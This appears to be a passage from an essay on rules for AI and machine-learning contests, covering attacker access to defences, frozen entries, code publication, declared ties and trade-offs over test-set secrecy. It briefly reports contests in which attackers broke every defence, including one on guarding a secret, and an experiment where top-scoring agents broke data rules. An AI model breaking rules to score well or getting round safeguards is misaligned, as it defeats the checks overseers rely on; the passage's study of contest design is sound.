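Letting attackers study the finished entry produces the most revealing new test cases for safeguards. The evidence for this rule is unusually direct because researchers attacked the same methods with and without studying them first. The winning defence in the NeurIPS 2017 contest did well on average against attackers who couldn't see it, but its published version failed completely once attackers could study it. The 2024 contest on guarding a secret used this rule from the start, and attackers broke every defence.

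If attackers break every defence, the organiser needs another way to rank the defences, such as by the number of teams that broke each one. Skilled attackers also need enough time and a reason to take part.

Freezing entries favours the attackers because it stops defenders from repairing their safeguards when they notice an attack, as a company could outside the contest. An organiser who wants to measure defenders' ability to make these repairs can hold several rounds, as Amazon did, and freeze entries within each round.

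### Published code

Publishing the winning code lets outsiders check for rule violations, reproduce the result and build on it. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, only the code revealed that the best-scoring agents had broken the data rules.

Organisers differ in when they require publication. ARC Prize requires contestants to publish before they receive their official private scores, so nobody can see their score and then decide to keep a good method secret. Stanford AIMS required the top ten teams to publish as a condition of appearing in the final ranking.

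For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize also paid teams to publish code during the contest. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, for the period ending 30 June, by publishing a system in which a small language model plays the games by writing and running Python. Rivals then had months to copy it, but Tufa Labs still won the contest in December with 72.56%. This is only one case, and a weaker team might have lost its lead after publishing.

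The entries in the AI Cyber Challenge showed that publishing code does not make it usable. Requiring publication also deters companies that want to sell their method. Neither ARC Prize nor Stanford AIMS compared teams that had to publish with teams that didn't have to, so nobody can tell from these contests how many strong entrants the rule kept away.

### Declared ties

A strict ranking orders entries by any difference in score, even one too small to show that one entry is better, so first place can be arbitrary. In the CODS contest, the winner's final score was 57.002 and the runner-up's was 56.775, a lead of 0.227 points. One more success in the hidden part of the execution track would have added about 1.6 points. Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 80 combinations of scoring weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

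Organisers can instead declare a tie and divide the prize when the leaders' results are too close to separate. They need case-by-case results to do this well, since two entries may have similar scores but disagree on many cases. Ties can also overlap, as when A is indistinguishable from B, and B from C, but A is clearly better than C. The simplest solution is to share the prize between the leader and every entry that the test can't distinguish from it.

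Chance can also decide who reaches a fixed target. In 2026 the four teams that passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 shared a bonus of $150,000. On a test of 120 tasks, an entry that solves 82% on average has nearly a one in four chance of reaching 85%, while one that solves 88% on average has about a one in eight chance of missing it. The Alignment Research Center's rule of generating more test cases when finalists are close is better where cases are easy to generate.

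The argument for ties uses the same arithmetic as the argument for large test sets. Their main drawback is that they make the contest less appealing, because a shared prize is a weaker incentive and makes a less exciting announcement.

### Tests of the rules themselves

Researchers have scored the same entries with and without fresh data, and attacked the same defences with and without knowledge of how they worked. Comparisons for limited feedback come from simulations. Support for the rules on running code, computing limits and publication comes mostly from argument and from experience in individual contests.

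Scoring the same entries twice can't show how people would have behaved under different rules. Kaggle contestants, for example, may overfit little because they know a private test will decide the prize. A large platform could measure how feedback changes behavior by randomly assigning teams to see their scores daily, weekly or not at all, then testing everyone on the same fresh cases. The gap between the daily group's earlier scores and its final scores would show how much it had overfitted, and comparing final scores across groups would show how much the others had lost by getting less feedback.

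### Where the rules conflict

Keeping a test set secret protects it from contestants but also prevents outsiders from checking it for errors. Wu and Keogh found mislabelled anomalies in public collections because anyone could download the data. In a private set, a fault like the one in the contest on extraterrestrial signals may go unnoticed until a winning entry exploits it. The organiser can publish the test after the results, but then has to pay for a new one. Letting a few independent reviewers inspect the private cases beforehand is cheaper, but carries some risk of a leak.

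Publishing a safeguard's code lets researchers check it but also lets attackers practise on it. Attackers may still obtain or reconstruct a secret safeguard, and a contest that tests only secret safeguards doesn't measure how well they would hold up if that happened.

An organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger test set and fresh data for a later contest. With enough money to label 4,800 cases, the organiser can use them all in one contest and have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference between the two detectors. Saving half for a second contest lowers that chance to about 50% in each. For a new safety problem, the leading entries may differ by ten points or more, so a few hundred cases can be enough to tell them apart, and it makes sense to save the rest for later. Once the leaders are within a point of each other, the larger test is the better use of the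 money.
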